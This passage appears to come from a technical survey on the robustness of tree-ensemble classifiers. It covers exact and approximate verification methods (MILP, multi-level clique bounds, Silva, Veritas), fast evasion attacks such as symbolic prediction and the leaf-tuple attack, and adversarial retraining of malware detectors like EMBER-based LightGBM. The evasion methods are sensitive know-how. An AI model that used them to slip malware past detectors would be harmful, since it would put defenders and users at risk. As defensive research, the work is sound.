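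The smallest change that moves a sample into a box leaves each feature already inside its interval unchanged and moves every other feature to the nearest end of its interval. The L-infinity distance to the leaf is the largest of these moves. If the detector is a single tree, r* is the distance to the nearest benign leaf. For example, the third tree of the three-tree ensemble, used alone, gives the sample a score of +0.3. The sample has x2 = 0.80, and the nearest ends of the two benign leaves are at 0.70 and 0.50. The leaves are therefore 0.10 and 0.30 away, so r* is 0.10.

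For a tree with n nodes and d features, this takes time proportional to n × d. Chen and colleagues also give a version that takes time proportional to n alone, because it keeps track of the largest change so far as it moves down each path and updates only the feature under test. Exact verification of one tree therefore takes little more time than reading the tree, but it becomes difficult when trees are added together.

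### Why pairs of boxes are enough

A combination of leaves, one from each tree, matters only if some input within the attacker's budget reaches all of them, and so lies in all of their boxes. There are too many combinations to check one by one. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have about 10^18, as Devos, Meert and Davis note in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020).

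If every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a common point. To see why, consider the intervals that the boxes span on a single feature. Every two of these intervals overlap. The others all start at or before the largest lower end, and they overlap the interval that starts there, so they must extend past that lower end. A point just above it therefore lies in all the intervals. Choosing such a point for each feature gives an input that lies in every box. Most shapes lack this property. For example, three sticks laid out as a triangle touch in pairs, but no point lies on all three.

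The inputs within an L-infinity budget of a sample form a box, so the argument applies to them too. If several leaf boxes each overlap this box and every pair of them overlaps, one input within the budget reaches all of those leaves.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. Each leaf within reach becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves whose boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the nodes fall into K parts, one per tree, with no edges inside a part. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two share an edge. A clique of K nodes must therefore contain exactly one leaf per tree, and by the pairwise property, some allowed input reaches all of those leaves. The sample is robust exactly when no such clique has leaf values that sum to zero or less.

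With a budget of 0.30, all seven leaves of the three-tree ensemble are within reach. Every pair of leaves from different trees overlaps except one, because the tree 1 leaf requires x1 above 0.40 and the tree 2 leaf requires x1 at most 0.25. Nine of the 12 combinations are therefore cliques, and they match the nine regions that enumeration produced.

This view also gives a sharper account of how hard exact verification is. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, it takes

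min{ O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d) }

time. The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf per tree. The second comes from a known limit on the number of maximal cliques in a graph of d-dimensional boxes. It is polynomial in the size of the ensemble if the number of features is fixed. With 500 trees of 64 leaves and only two features, the second term is about 4 billion, while the first has more than 900 digits. With EMBER2024's 2,568 features, the second term is far larger than the first and no help at all. The result does not conflict with NP-completeness, because the 3-SAT construction needs a new feature for every variable.

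### From single trees to merged groups

The fastest bound to compute, the tree-by-tree bound, ignores the edges. It is the sum, over all trees, of the lowest value among each tree's leaves within reach. The true score cannot fall below this sum, so a positive sum certifies the sample at that budget. Chen and colleagues point out that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had used a bound of this kind earlier the same year.

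The last two columns of the table compare it with a tighter bound for the file at (0.30, 0.80).

| Budget | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree-by-tree bound | Bound with trees 1 and 2 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 to just below 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exactly 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Above 0.10 and below 0.30 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
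| Exactly 0.30 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The tree-by-tree bound certifies a radius of 0.10 but no larger. Just beyond that radius, tree 1 can return −0.2 if x1 rises above 0.40, and tree 2 can return −0.7 if x1 drops to 0.25. The bound adds both values, although no file can meet both conditions on x1.

Merging trees 1 and 2 removes the contradiction. The algorithm treats each overlapping pair of their leaves as one leaf of a larger tree. The new leaf's box is the intersection of the two boxes, and its value is the sum of the two values. Three pairs overlap, with values 0.3 (x1 at most 0.25), 1.5 (x1 between the thresholds) and 0.3 (x1 above 0.40), so the merged tree never returns less than 0.3. With tree 3 added, the total is at least 0.1 for any budget below 0.30, so the bound certifies every radius below the exact r*. Tree 3 does not need to be merged, because it tests a different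 feature and cannot conflict with the other two.

The multi-level algorithm splits the K trees into groups of T, lists the combinations of overlapping leaf boxes within each group, and merges each group into one tree. Each further level does the same to the merged trees, for L levels in total. After any level, the sum of the remaining trees' lowest values is a valid bound. The bound gets tighter as T or L grows and becomes exact once a single tree is left, which takes about log K levels (to base T). The last levels can take exponential time, but a defender can stop early and keep the latest bound, as Chen and colleagues do in their experiments.

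They also give an intermediate method that uses some edges without merging. It puts the trees in a row and allows only sequences of leaves in which each leaf overlaps the one before it. Dynamic programming finds the lowest-valued sequence. For each leaf, it stores the leaf's own value plus the lowest total stored at any overlapping leaf of the previous tree. The result is only a lower bound, because leaves further apart in the row may not overlap, so the order of the trees matters. For the three-tree ensemble, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the exact answer because the conflicting trees are neighbours. In the order 1, 3, 2 they are not, and the certified radius drops back to 0.10.

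Each of these bounds covers one budget, so Chen and colleagues use ten steps of binary search to find a radius. The method also works for any box around the sample, with a different range for each feature. For example, a defender can let one feature take any value and hold the rest fixed to test the model's sensitivity to that feature on a single file. On digit images, Chen and colleagues found many pixels that cannot change the verdict on their own, whatever their value.

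### Speed and tightness on general benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared the multi-level bound with the MILP and with its linear relaxation, which supplies the first bound in branch and bound. The table covers ordinary boosted trees, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and changes measured in L-infinity distance. Times are per sample. Averages cover 500 samples, except those marked with a dagger, which cover only 50 because the runs took so long.

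| Dataset | Features | Trees | Exact r* | MILP time | Relaxation bound | Relaxation time | Multi-level bound | Multi-level time | Bound as share of r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.064 | 0.009 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s | 99% |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.015 | 0.026 s | 0.042 | 0.018 s | 86% |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 0.030 | 4.64 s | 0.008 | 2.67 s | 0.026 | 0.101 s | 87% |
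| covtype | 54 | 80 | 0.028† | 355 s† | 0.005† | 154 s† | 0.022 | 3.39 s | 79% |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.011† | 367 s† | 0.003† | 332 s† | 0.011 | 5.14 s | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.014† | 1,150 s† | 0.003† | 898 s† | 0.012 | 11.8 s | 86% |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 0.0028† | 68 min† | 0.00035† | 50 min† | 0.0022 | 1.29 s | 79% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 23.0 s | 0.016 | 11.6 s | 0.046 | 0.585 s | 81% |

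The difference in running time is largest on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. The multi-level bound takes 1.29 seconds per sample and reaches 79% of r*, while the MILP takes 68 minutes to compute r* exactly. For the 500,000 test samples, one machine would need about a week with the bound and about 65 years with the MILP. On the smallest models, the exact value takes a fraction of a second to compute, so a defender has no reason to use the bound.

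The linear relaxation is a poor compromise. On the large models, it takes nearly as long as the MILP, and its bounds are about an eighth to a third of r*. It is not always the loosest option, since its bound of 0.15 for the three-tree ensemble is better than the tree-by-tree bound, though still only half of r*.

The 79% for HIGGS divides an average over 500 samples by an average over 50, so the choice of samples could have made it too high or too low. It is also a ratio of averages, so the bound may be much looser for some samples. Even so, a bound this tight loses little when the aim is to measure verified accuracy at a fixed budget. If it always reached 80% of r*, a defender testing a budget of 0.10 would fail to certify only those samples whose r* lies between 0.10 and 0.125.

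Results were similar for ensembles that Chen and colleagues had trained to resist evasion. On the robust HIGGS model, the bound took 1.41 seconds and reached 75% of r*, while the MILP took 59 minutes. The lowest share of r* on these benchmarks was 70%, on covtype. For a robust MNIST model with 200 trees, the bound certified 78% of the test images at a budget of 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the MILP.

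Dynamic programming tightened most of the bounds a little, but the added time varied. On the ordinary HIGGS model, it raised the bound from 79% to 82% of r* and the running time from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. On the robust HIGGS model, it raised the bound from 75% to 82% of r* and the running time from 1.41 to only 4.25 seconds.

### Other distances

All of this relies on the L-infinity budget being a box. An attacker with an L1 or L2 budget shares it among the features, so a large change to one leaves less for the others. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to every Lp distance, including L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity.

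For a single tree, the nearest point of a leaf box is the same under all these distances, because each feature either stays the same or moves to the nearest end of its interval. Only the formula for the length of the change differs, so verification still takes linear time.

For ensembles, the pairwise test can fail. Suppose the attacker of the three-tree ensemble has an L1 budget of 0.32. The leaf at x1 = 0.25 is 0.05 away and the leaf at x2 = 0.50 is 0.30 away, so the attacker can reach either one, and their boxes overlap. But reaching both takes a total change of 0.35, which exceeds the budget. Wang and colleagues therefore add a check to the merging step. After intersecting the boxes of a combination, the algorithm discards the combination if the intersection is farther from the sample than the budget allows. The check takes time proportional to the number of features.

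The bound can still be loose when there is more than one group, because each group may use the whole budget. With trees 1 and 2 merged and tree 3 separate, the L1 bound certifies only radii below 0.30. It reaches the exact value of 0.35 once all three trees are merged.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with ensembles of 20 trees, using groups of three trees and two levels. The share of samples that the method failed to certify matched the exact result on four datasets and was 8.8% instead of 8.6% on the fifth. Computing the bound was two to eight times as fast as solving the MILP, a much smaller speedup than on HIGGS, probably because the MILP takes less than a tenth of a second on models this small.

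The choice of distance can change how hard the problem is in principle. The clearest case is an ensemble of decision stumps, trees with a single test. For L-infinity, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) shows how to verify such an ensemble exactly and quickly, since each feature can take its worst value within the allowed distance independently of the others. L0 limits only how many features change, so the attacker does best by changing the few that lower the score the most, which can be found by sorting.

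For L1, L2 and the distances in between, the problem is NP-complete. Wang and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem, which asks whether items of enough total value can fit within a weight limit. Each feature corresponds to an item whose weight is the share of the budget needed to cross the feature's threshold and whose value is the resulting drop in the score. They compute a lower bound by dividing the budget into small steps and rounding so that the bound stays valid. On ensembles of 20 stumps, this method was 40 to 120 times faster than the MILP and left at most 0.1 percentage points more samples uncertified.

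The exact L0 results show the risk of relying on one distance. Wang and colleagues had trained these stump ensembles for robustness in L-infinity distance, but changing a single pixel per image could still raise the test error to about 26% in the 2-against-6 task. On the breast-cancer data, which has ten features, changing one feature could raise it to about 96%. An L-infinity certificate may offer little protection against a malware author who can set one header field to any value, because that attack is limited in the number of features it changes, not in how much it changes them.

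### Splitting the budget box

An alternative to merging upwards from the trees is to start with the set of changed inputs and split it until every piece has a clear verdict. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) does this with a tool called Silva. Abstract interpretation is a technique for checking computer programs. The checker runs a program on a simply described set of inputs, rather than on one input at a time, and computes a set that is sure to contain every possible output.

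Silva starts with the whole budget box and computes the range of scores it allows, tree by tree. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, every input in the box gets the same label. Otherwise Silva splits the box along the leaves of the next tree and repeats the calculation on each piece. For the three-tree ensemble with a budget of 0.29, the first lower bound is −1.1, which is below zero, so Silva splits the box on tree 1. This gives one piece with x1 at most 0.40 and one with x1 above 0.40. The lowest possible score in each piece is 0.1, so the proof is complete after one split.

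When a piece lies entirely on the benign side, every input in it is an evasion, and Silva returns the whole piece as a counterexample. Ranzato and Zanella prove that the method is complete, meaning that it always settles whether the sample is robust, given enough time and memory. The proof requires each test to split a box exactly into boxes, which holds when every test uses one feature. For tests that combine several features, the framework needs shapes other than boxes. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a related method that translates the tree and the attacker's changes into a small program and analyses it. That method's extension to ensembles is not complete.

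Completeness again requires a lot of computation. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes Silva as stacking the trees, so that each leaf of one tree becomes the root of the next and the number of leaves grows very quickly. Silva limits this growth with several optimisations, including a search that tries the most suspicious pieces first.

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, with changes of one grey level per pixel, Silva was usually faster than VoTE.

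| Model | Silva | VoTE |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 20 s | 11 s |
| Random forest, 50 trees of depth 10 | 4,353 s | 7,704 s |
| Boosted trees, 100 of depth 10 | 147 s | 974 s |
| Boosted trees, 150 of depth 10 | 9,459 s, share of robust images known to within 0.4 points | Over 7 hours |

The robust shares from the two tools differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, and Ranzato and Zanella could not explain why. They had trained a separate model for each tool, which may account for some of the difference.

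A few samples can take far longer to verify than the average. Silva settled 99.79% of the test samples in a dataset of electric motor sensor readings in under 30 seconds each, for a boosted ensemble of 25 trees with depth 7, but the hardest sample took about 23 minutes. A defender who needs a certificate for every file has to plan for such cases or accept some timeouts.

### Searching for the worst combination: Veritas

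*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) identifies three weaknesses in the multi-level method. It takes few steps, each far harder than the last, so it tends to stall early. Much of the merging does not improve the bound, because the algorithm cannot identify which combinations matter. It also produces an actual evasion only if it runs to the end. The paper's tool, Veritas, explores the same graph in small steps and always works on the most threatening combination it has found.

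Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. A partial combination has leaves from some of the trees, and those leaves must share a common box. Its priority is the total value of the leaves chosen so far plus an estimate of what the other trees will add. This estimate is optimistic from the attacker's point of view because it uses the lowest leaf value in each remaining tree that is still compatible with the common box. The method is the A* search used in route planning, with the score in place of the distance.

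For the three-tree ensemble with a budget of 0.30, the search runs as follows.

1. The empty combination has priority −1.5, the tree-by-tree bound.
2. Choosing a leaf of tree 1 gives two partial combinations, both with priority −0.3. The leaf with x1 at most 0.40 has a value of 1.0 and leaves both leaves of tree 2 open. The leaf with x1 above 0.40 has a value of −0.2 but rules out the −0.7 leaf of tree 2.
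3. Veritas extends the one with x1 at most 0.40. Adding the leaf of tree 2 with x1 at most 0.25 keeps the priority at −0.3, and the alternative leaf raises it to 0.9.
4. Extending the −0.3 combination with the leaf of tree 3 at x2 ≤ 0.50 completes it, with a score of −0.3.

No unfinished combination has a lower priority, so −0.3 is the lowest score within the budget. The point (0.25, 0.50) is an evasion, and Veritas did not need to explore the combination with priority 0.9.

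The guess is never too high, so the lowest priority on the list is always a valid lower bound on the score. To find evasions early as well, Veritas gives the guess less weight at first, which pushes the search towards complete combinations, each with a box of concrete inputs. As the weight returns to normal, the lower and upper bounds converge on the exact value.

The most relevant comparison with the multi-level method used boosted trees of depth 5 on MNIST. Each method ran 1,260 searches for a certified radius, with ten seconds and 4 GB of memory for each of the ten steps. Veritas gave a tighter bound on the score every time, but this improved the radius in only 15.5% of the searches and left it the same in the rest. In 99% of cases, Veritas also proved that its radius could not be improved. It reached the multi-level method's best bound faster in 98% of the calculations, and more than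 1,000 times faster in 59%.

The gain in tightness was larger on harder problems. Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 problems for each of four datasets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees. Each problem was to find the ensemble's highest output within a random region, which can be much larger than the neighbourhood of one sample. Veritas solved three to five times as many problems exactly. In their 2021 ICML paper, Devos and colleagues emphasise the method's performance under strict time limits.

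Veritas also accepts constraints on the inputs, and discards a partial combination as soon as it breaks one. In one demonstration, it searched for the few extra title words that would most raise a model's forecast of a YouTube video's views. Adding "big" and "trailers" to "live, breaking, news, war" raised the forecast a hundredfold. A defender could similarly search for the few extra imports that would most lower a file's malware score.

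### More than two classes

A detector that only separates malicious from benign files needs nothing further. But some classifiers also name the malware family, so the attacker wants the benign class to outscore every family. Earlier verifiers handle several classes by comparing two at a time. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, show that these comparisons can fail to determine whether the attacker can succeed.

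Their example has three classes, and the attacker wants class 0. One input gives the classes 15, 6 and 18 votes, so class 0 beats class 1 but loses to class 2. Another gives 16, 20 and 8 votes, so class 0 beats class 2 but loses to class 1. In this ensemble, no input lets class 0 beat both. The pairwise method cannot detect this because it searches for a solution to each comparison separately. Its certificates remain valid, since class 0 can never win if some other class always beats it. But when class 0 can beat each other class on some input, the method cannot always tell whether an evasion exists.

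The multi-class version of Veritas compares the target class with its strongest rival at every step of the search. Across six standard datasets, the pairwise method was inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests. The multi-class version settled all of these cases. For random forests it took about as long as the pairwise method, or less on some datasets. For boosted trees it was much slower, averaging up to 0.84 seconds compared with at most 0.02 for the pairwise method, because it has to consider the trees of every class at once. The ensembles were kept small, with 5 to 20 boosted trees per class, so that no run would time out.

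### Verification times since 2024

The faster methods have not replaced the MILP. Devos, Cascioli and Davis say the 2016 formulation is still the most widely used approach, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) uses a MILP to check the models it compares. In that paper, verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests. Ranzato and Zanella found the same on digit images but the opposite on the motor data, so the type of ensemble does not reliably predict how hard verification will be.

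The clearest speed gains of 2025 and 2026, such as the optimised MILP of Varshney and colleagues, have been for the sensitivity question. For per-sample bounds on r*, the multi-level method and Veritas still appear to be the main alternatives to an exact solver. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues instead speed up verification by restricting the ensemble during training, so that verification takes only polynomial time.

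## Fast attacks, and training on the evasions they find

Verifiers measure how far an attacker must move a sample to evade the model, and adversarial training tries to increase that distance. The defender finds inputs that evade the current model, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and continues training. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree changes the model, so old evasions may stop working and the defender has to search again.

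This takes millions of searches. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked 11,876 training images in each of 1,000 boosting rounds, or almost 12 million attacks. The MILP takes an average of 23 seconds per image on a finished 1,000-tree model for the same two digits, and at that rate these attacks would take more than eight years. The MILP would be faster in the early rounds, when there are few trees, but on larger models a single exact solution can take an hour. A malware detector needs even more searches. Attacking each of the 300,000 malicious files in EMBER's training set once per tree would take 30 million searches for a 100-tree model.

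Training, however, can use any evasion within the budget, not just the nearest, because the next tree can be fitted to correct the mistake. A fast attack is therefore good enough even if it finds only an upper bound on r*.

### Symbolic prediction

The fast attack of Kantchelian and colleagues repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong verdict, and stops when the verdict flips. It therefore aims for a small L0 distance (few changed features) and ignores the size of each change.

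Finding the best single change is the slow step. A brute-force search needs to try only one value in each interval between thresholds, but it must run the sample through every tree for each value. The ensemble has about as many intervals as internal nodes, so the search takes O(|f| |T| log(|f|/|T|)) time, where |f| is the size of the model and |T| is the number of trees.

Symbolic prediction goes through each tree only once, using a sample that equals the original except that one feature, not yet chosen, may take any value. At each node, the algorithm follows only the branches that can be reached by changing at most one feature. At each leaf that requires a change, it records the feature, the interval of values that leads there, and the difference between this leaf's value and that of the leaf the original sample reaches. A final pass sorts the records from all trees and finds the feature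 and interval with the largest total difference.

The whole search takes O(|f| log |f|) time. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, that is roughly 280 times fewer steps than brute force, ignoring constant factors.

For the file at (0.30, 0.80), which scores 1.8 on the three-tree ensemble, the algorithm compares four changes.

| Change | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
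| Lower x1 to 0.25 or less | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Raise x1 above 0.40 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Lower x2 to between 0.50 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lower x2 to 0.50 or less | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Either change to x1 lowers the score to 0.6, and the attack treats the two as equal even though one is twice as large. In the second step it lowers x2 to 0.50 or less, which brings the score to −0.3. It has then changed two features, which equals the exact r* in L0 distance. On other ensembles it can change more features than necessary, because a greedy search misses features that help only in combination.

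### The leaf-tuple attack

For distances that depend on the size of the changes, *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents an attack that works in the opposite direction, starting from an input that already evades the model and moving it towards the original sample.

Attacks designed for neural networks usually take many small steps, which work badly on trees because the score stays constant until the input crosses a threshold. The leaf-tuple attack instead steps between combinations of leaves, with one leaf per tree. As in verification, a combination is valid if its leaf boxes overlap. The score is constant within the overlap, and a combination's distance is measured from the sample to the nearest point of the overlap. At each iteration, the attack lists the valid combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree, discards those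 that no longer evade, and moves to the nearest of the rest. It stops when none is nearer than the current one.

The attack only needs to try the trees whose leaves form the edge of the shared box where the current point lies, because only those trees can keep the point from moving closer to the sample. Zhang and colleagues prove that every improving step changes the leaf reached in one of these trees. On an MNIST model with 400 trees, the attack examined about 368 combinations per iteration and stopped after about 159 iterations. Each iteration took about as much computation as one ordinary prediction.

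The attack can get stuck, as the three-tree ensemble shows. From (0.20, 0.45) it moves straight to (0.25, 0.50), the exact optimum. From (0.60, 0.30) it moves x1 to just above 0.40 and x2 to 0.50, an L1 distance of 0.40, and stops. A better evasion exists at distance 0.35, but reaching it requires changing the leaves of both tree 1 and tree 2. Changing only one gives either an impossible combination or a malicious score of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 20 random starting points and keep the best result.

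They compared the attack with the MILP on ordinary boosted trees and on models hardened by worst-case split training. The table shows the average time per sample on 20 processor threads, with distance measured in the L-infinity norm. For the slowest models, the MILP averages cover fewer samples.

| Dataset | Model | Attack time | MILP time | Attack's distance divided by r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
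| Web spam | Ordinary | 0.051 s | 27.5 s | 1.25 |
| Web spam | Hardened | 0.031 s | 129 s | 1.13 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | Ordinary | 0.222 s | 28.7 s | 1.49 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | Hardened | 0.275 s | 177 s | 1.06 |
| MNIST, ten digits | Ordinary | 0.237 s | 375 s | 2.07 |
| MNIST, ten digits | Hardened | 0.234 s | 20 min | 1.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.370 s | 15 min | 2.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hardened | 0.412 s | 74 min | 1.25 |
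| HIGGS | Ordinary | 0.036 s | 52 min | 1.00 |
| HIGGS | Hardened | 0.050 s | 73 min | 1.11 |

On the ordinary web-spam model, the leaf-tuple attack was more than 500 times as fast as the MILP, and its evasions were 25% farther away than necessary. On ordinary image models, its evasions were about twice as far away as necessary, but those found by competing attacks were even farther away. On the ordinary ten-digit model, Cube, an earlier attack for tree ensembles, found evasions at 4 times r*, and two attacks that use only the model's predicted labels found them at 8 and 14 times r*. For every random forest, the leaf-tuple attack found evasions within 7% of r* in L2 distance.

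These errors can distort comparisons between models. On ten digits, the hardened model's average distance is 10 times the ordinary model's when measured with the attack, but about 19 times when computed exactly. The attack's error is much larger on the ordinary model, so the hardening looks less effective than it was.

At 0.222 seconds each, 12 million leaf-tuple attacks would still take about a month. Zhang and colleagues propose the attack for evaluating robust models, where it has to run only once per test sample.

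### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues used symbolic prediction to train a hardened version of their classifier for handwritten 2s and 6s. They call this procedure adversarial boosting, and each round has three steps.

1. For every original training image, the attack changes up to 28 pixels so that the current ensemble's score moves as far as possible towards the wrong digit.
2. The program adds the altered images, with their correct labels, to the originals. This doubles the training set to 23,752 images.
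3. Gradient boosting fits the next tree to the combined set, and the program then replaces the altered images with new ones.

After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images, though the training set never held more than 24,000 images at once. The budget of 28 pixels is the length of the image's diagonal. Changing 28 of the 784 pixels does not make a 2 look like a 6 to a person, so the original labels remain correct.

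Kantchelian and colleagues had to raise the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6 to get an acceptable error rate, and they also halved the learning rate. The hardened model's test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original. This is a difference of one test image, so there was no visible loss of accuracy, but the difference is too small to show an improvement.

The hardened model was harder to evade in L0 distance than all the others, including the support vector machine that had been the hardest to evade. But it was significantly easier to evade than the original boosted trees in L1, L2 and L-infinity distance.

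The losses in robustness are better established than the gain in L0 distance. The distances for the original trees are exact, but those for the hardened model are only upper bounds on r*, because the MILP had not finished after a day. If an upper bound for the hardened model is below the exact distance for the original, robustness has certainly fallen. But a higher upper bound in L0 distance could partly mean that the solver did not find the nearest evasion. The comparison with the support vector machine is weaker still, since both distances are upper bounds.

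Kantchelian and colleagues do not explain the side effect, but a small example shows how it can arise. Suppose a detector relies on one feature, and an attacker must change it by 0.5 to cross the threshold. A hardened detector instead takes a majority vote of 21 features, each only 0.01 from its threshold. The attacker must now change 11 features, so the L0 distance rises from 1 to 11, but the L-infinity distance falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the L1 distance from 0.5 to 0.11. Training against changes to a few features favors models that spread their decisions over many features, however close the thresholds are. The greater depth may also have contributed, since Kantchelian and colleagues did not report an ordinary model of depth 6 for comparison.

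This matters for malware because attackers can make both kinds of change. L0 hardening addresses attacks that overwrite a header field, but an L0-hardened model may be more vulnerable than an ordinary one to added content, which shifts many features slightly. The experiment covers only two digits and 100 evaluation images, and Kantchelian and colleagues say it is unknown whether adversarial boosting would succeed on every dataset.

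### Retraining malware detectors on altered files

Recent studies of malware detectors generate evasions by altering files instead of using symbolic prediction. Automatic tools modify malware in ways meant to keep it working, and the defender adds the modified files' feature vectors to the training set. These examples are more realistic but much slower to produce. They also come from a fixed collection, whereas adversarial boosting makes new ones for every tree.

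In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) trained several models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs and hardened them with 1,033 adversarial examples. They ran eight attacks against each model on 200 malicious files that it detected, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack, and counted a file as robust if all eight failed. With that limit, running one attack on all 12,000 malicious training files could take more than eight days on a single processor, so repeating it for every tree is impractical.

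The next table compares adversarial training with two defences that restrict the features. AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

| Defence | Random forest: AUC | Random forest: robust | Boosted trees: AUC | Boosted trees: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, EMBER features | 96.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training, EMBER features | 97.6% | About 95% | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Only EMBER features that the example attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |
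| 40 features chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% | 92.3% | 99.0% |

For the boosted trees, adversarial training reduced the number of evading files from 50 to about 10 out of 200, with no loss of AUC. Restricting the features stopped more attacks but made the detectors worse at separating malware from benign software. The random forest's AUC rose after adversarial training, perhaps because it had more training data.

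AUC covers all alarm thresholds, but malware detectors usually run at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower. Gimenez and colleagues do not report detection at a fixed false-positive rate, so the retrained trees may raise more false alarms at the threshold a defender would use. The training examples and the test attacks also come from the same software package. The result shows that the retrained models resist familiar attacks run directly against them, but not how they would do against other methods.

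Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious files, then trained LightGBM on EMBER features with different amounts of the altered data. The files were in two collections, one labelled by malware family and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware. Before retraining, 26.1% of the altered files in the family collection and 72.9% in the type collection evaded a LightGBM model trained on unaltered files from the same collection.

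Adding correctly labelled altered files to the training set lowered both rates, apart from minor fluctuations. In the family collection, F1 on unaltered test data was 0.9960 before retraining and 0.9959 when altered files made up 20% of the training set. This suggests that overall accuracy held up, but false alarms could still have become more common. Before retraining, the model caught 99.22% of the malware, and 0.01% of its alarms were false. If the retrained model caught all the malware, an F1 of 0.9959 would mean that 0.8% of its alarms were false.

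Wrong labels could reverse the benefit of retraining. When altered files made up only 0.5% of the family training set but were all labeled "benign", the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. F1 stayed at 0.9960, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Košťál and Jureček used wrong labels to simulate a defender who takes labels from another detector, which the altered files may also fool. The risk is realistic because EMBER's labels come from antivirus verdicts. Retraining made evasion easier in the family collection once 20% of the altered files had the wrong label, but it still helped in the type collection at that level.

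The same five tools made the altered files for both training and testing, and none was run against the retrained models. An evasion built against one model may not work on another. Košťál and Jureček cite one tool that evaded EMBER's classifier in 54% of cases but MalConv in only 11%. Retraining on old evasions may therefore fix the old model's weak points but leave the new model with others. The family collection is also narrow. A model trained on it detected only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection, so that model's low initial evasion rate is weak evidence about other files.

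Neither study compares retraining on altered files with adding the same number of recent, unaltered ones. The comparison would be useful because all the tools had difficulty evading the EMBER2024 baseline of Joyce and colleagues, which is larger and uses newer data. Testing at several attack strengths would also help. Ponte and colleagues recommend this for all malware detectors because a model that resists one attack setting may fail at a slightly stronger one.

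A retrained detector can also miss files that the old one caught. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, known as regression. The detection rate can stay the same when this happens, because newly caught files can offset newly missed ones, so a defender has to compare the two versions file by file.

### Whether feature-space training carries over to files

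Symbolic prediction could supply millions of examples for malware training, but many of its feature vectors would not match any working program. Evidence is mixed on whether such examples help.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that a malware detector retrained on feature-space examples remained weaker against altered files than one retrained on 1,500 files from an alteration tool. Adding more feature-space examples did not close the gap. The tool made larger changes, and the paper suggests that the gap arises because the two kinds of attack search different regions of the feature space.

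*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) reports a better outcome on EMBER features. Its training method lets some features change more than others, based on patterns measured in the data, and one variant changes only selected features. The hardened models resisted attacks on actual files better than models trained with the same limit for every feature. The method uses gradients, which trees do not have, so it cannot be applied directly to a tree ensemble.

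The two results are compatible if the training changes have to resemble those that file edits cause, though the studies used different attacks and training methods. An L0 budget of 28 features would match those edits poorly, because it treats a header field that an attacker can overwrite the same as a feature that is hard to change without the source code, and it excludes an edit that shifts all 256 entries of the byte histogram.

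## Training trees on the worst-case split

Adversarial boosting changes the training data but not the tree-growing algorithm. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note that each batch of evasions affects only the trees trained after it, and the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the ensemble. They think this may be why the hardened digit model of Kantchelian and colleagues gained no robustness in L1, L2 or L-infinity distance. At every split of every tree, Chen and Zhang's method assumes that an attacker will push nearby training points across each candidate threshold, and rates the threshold by how well it still separates the classes.

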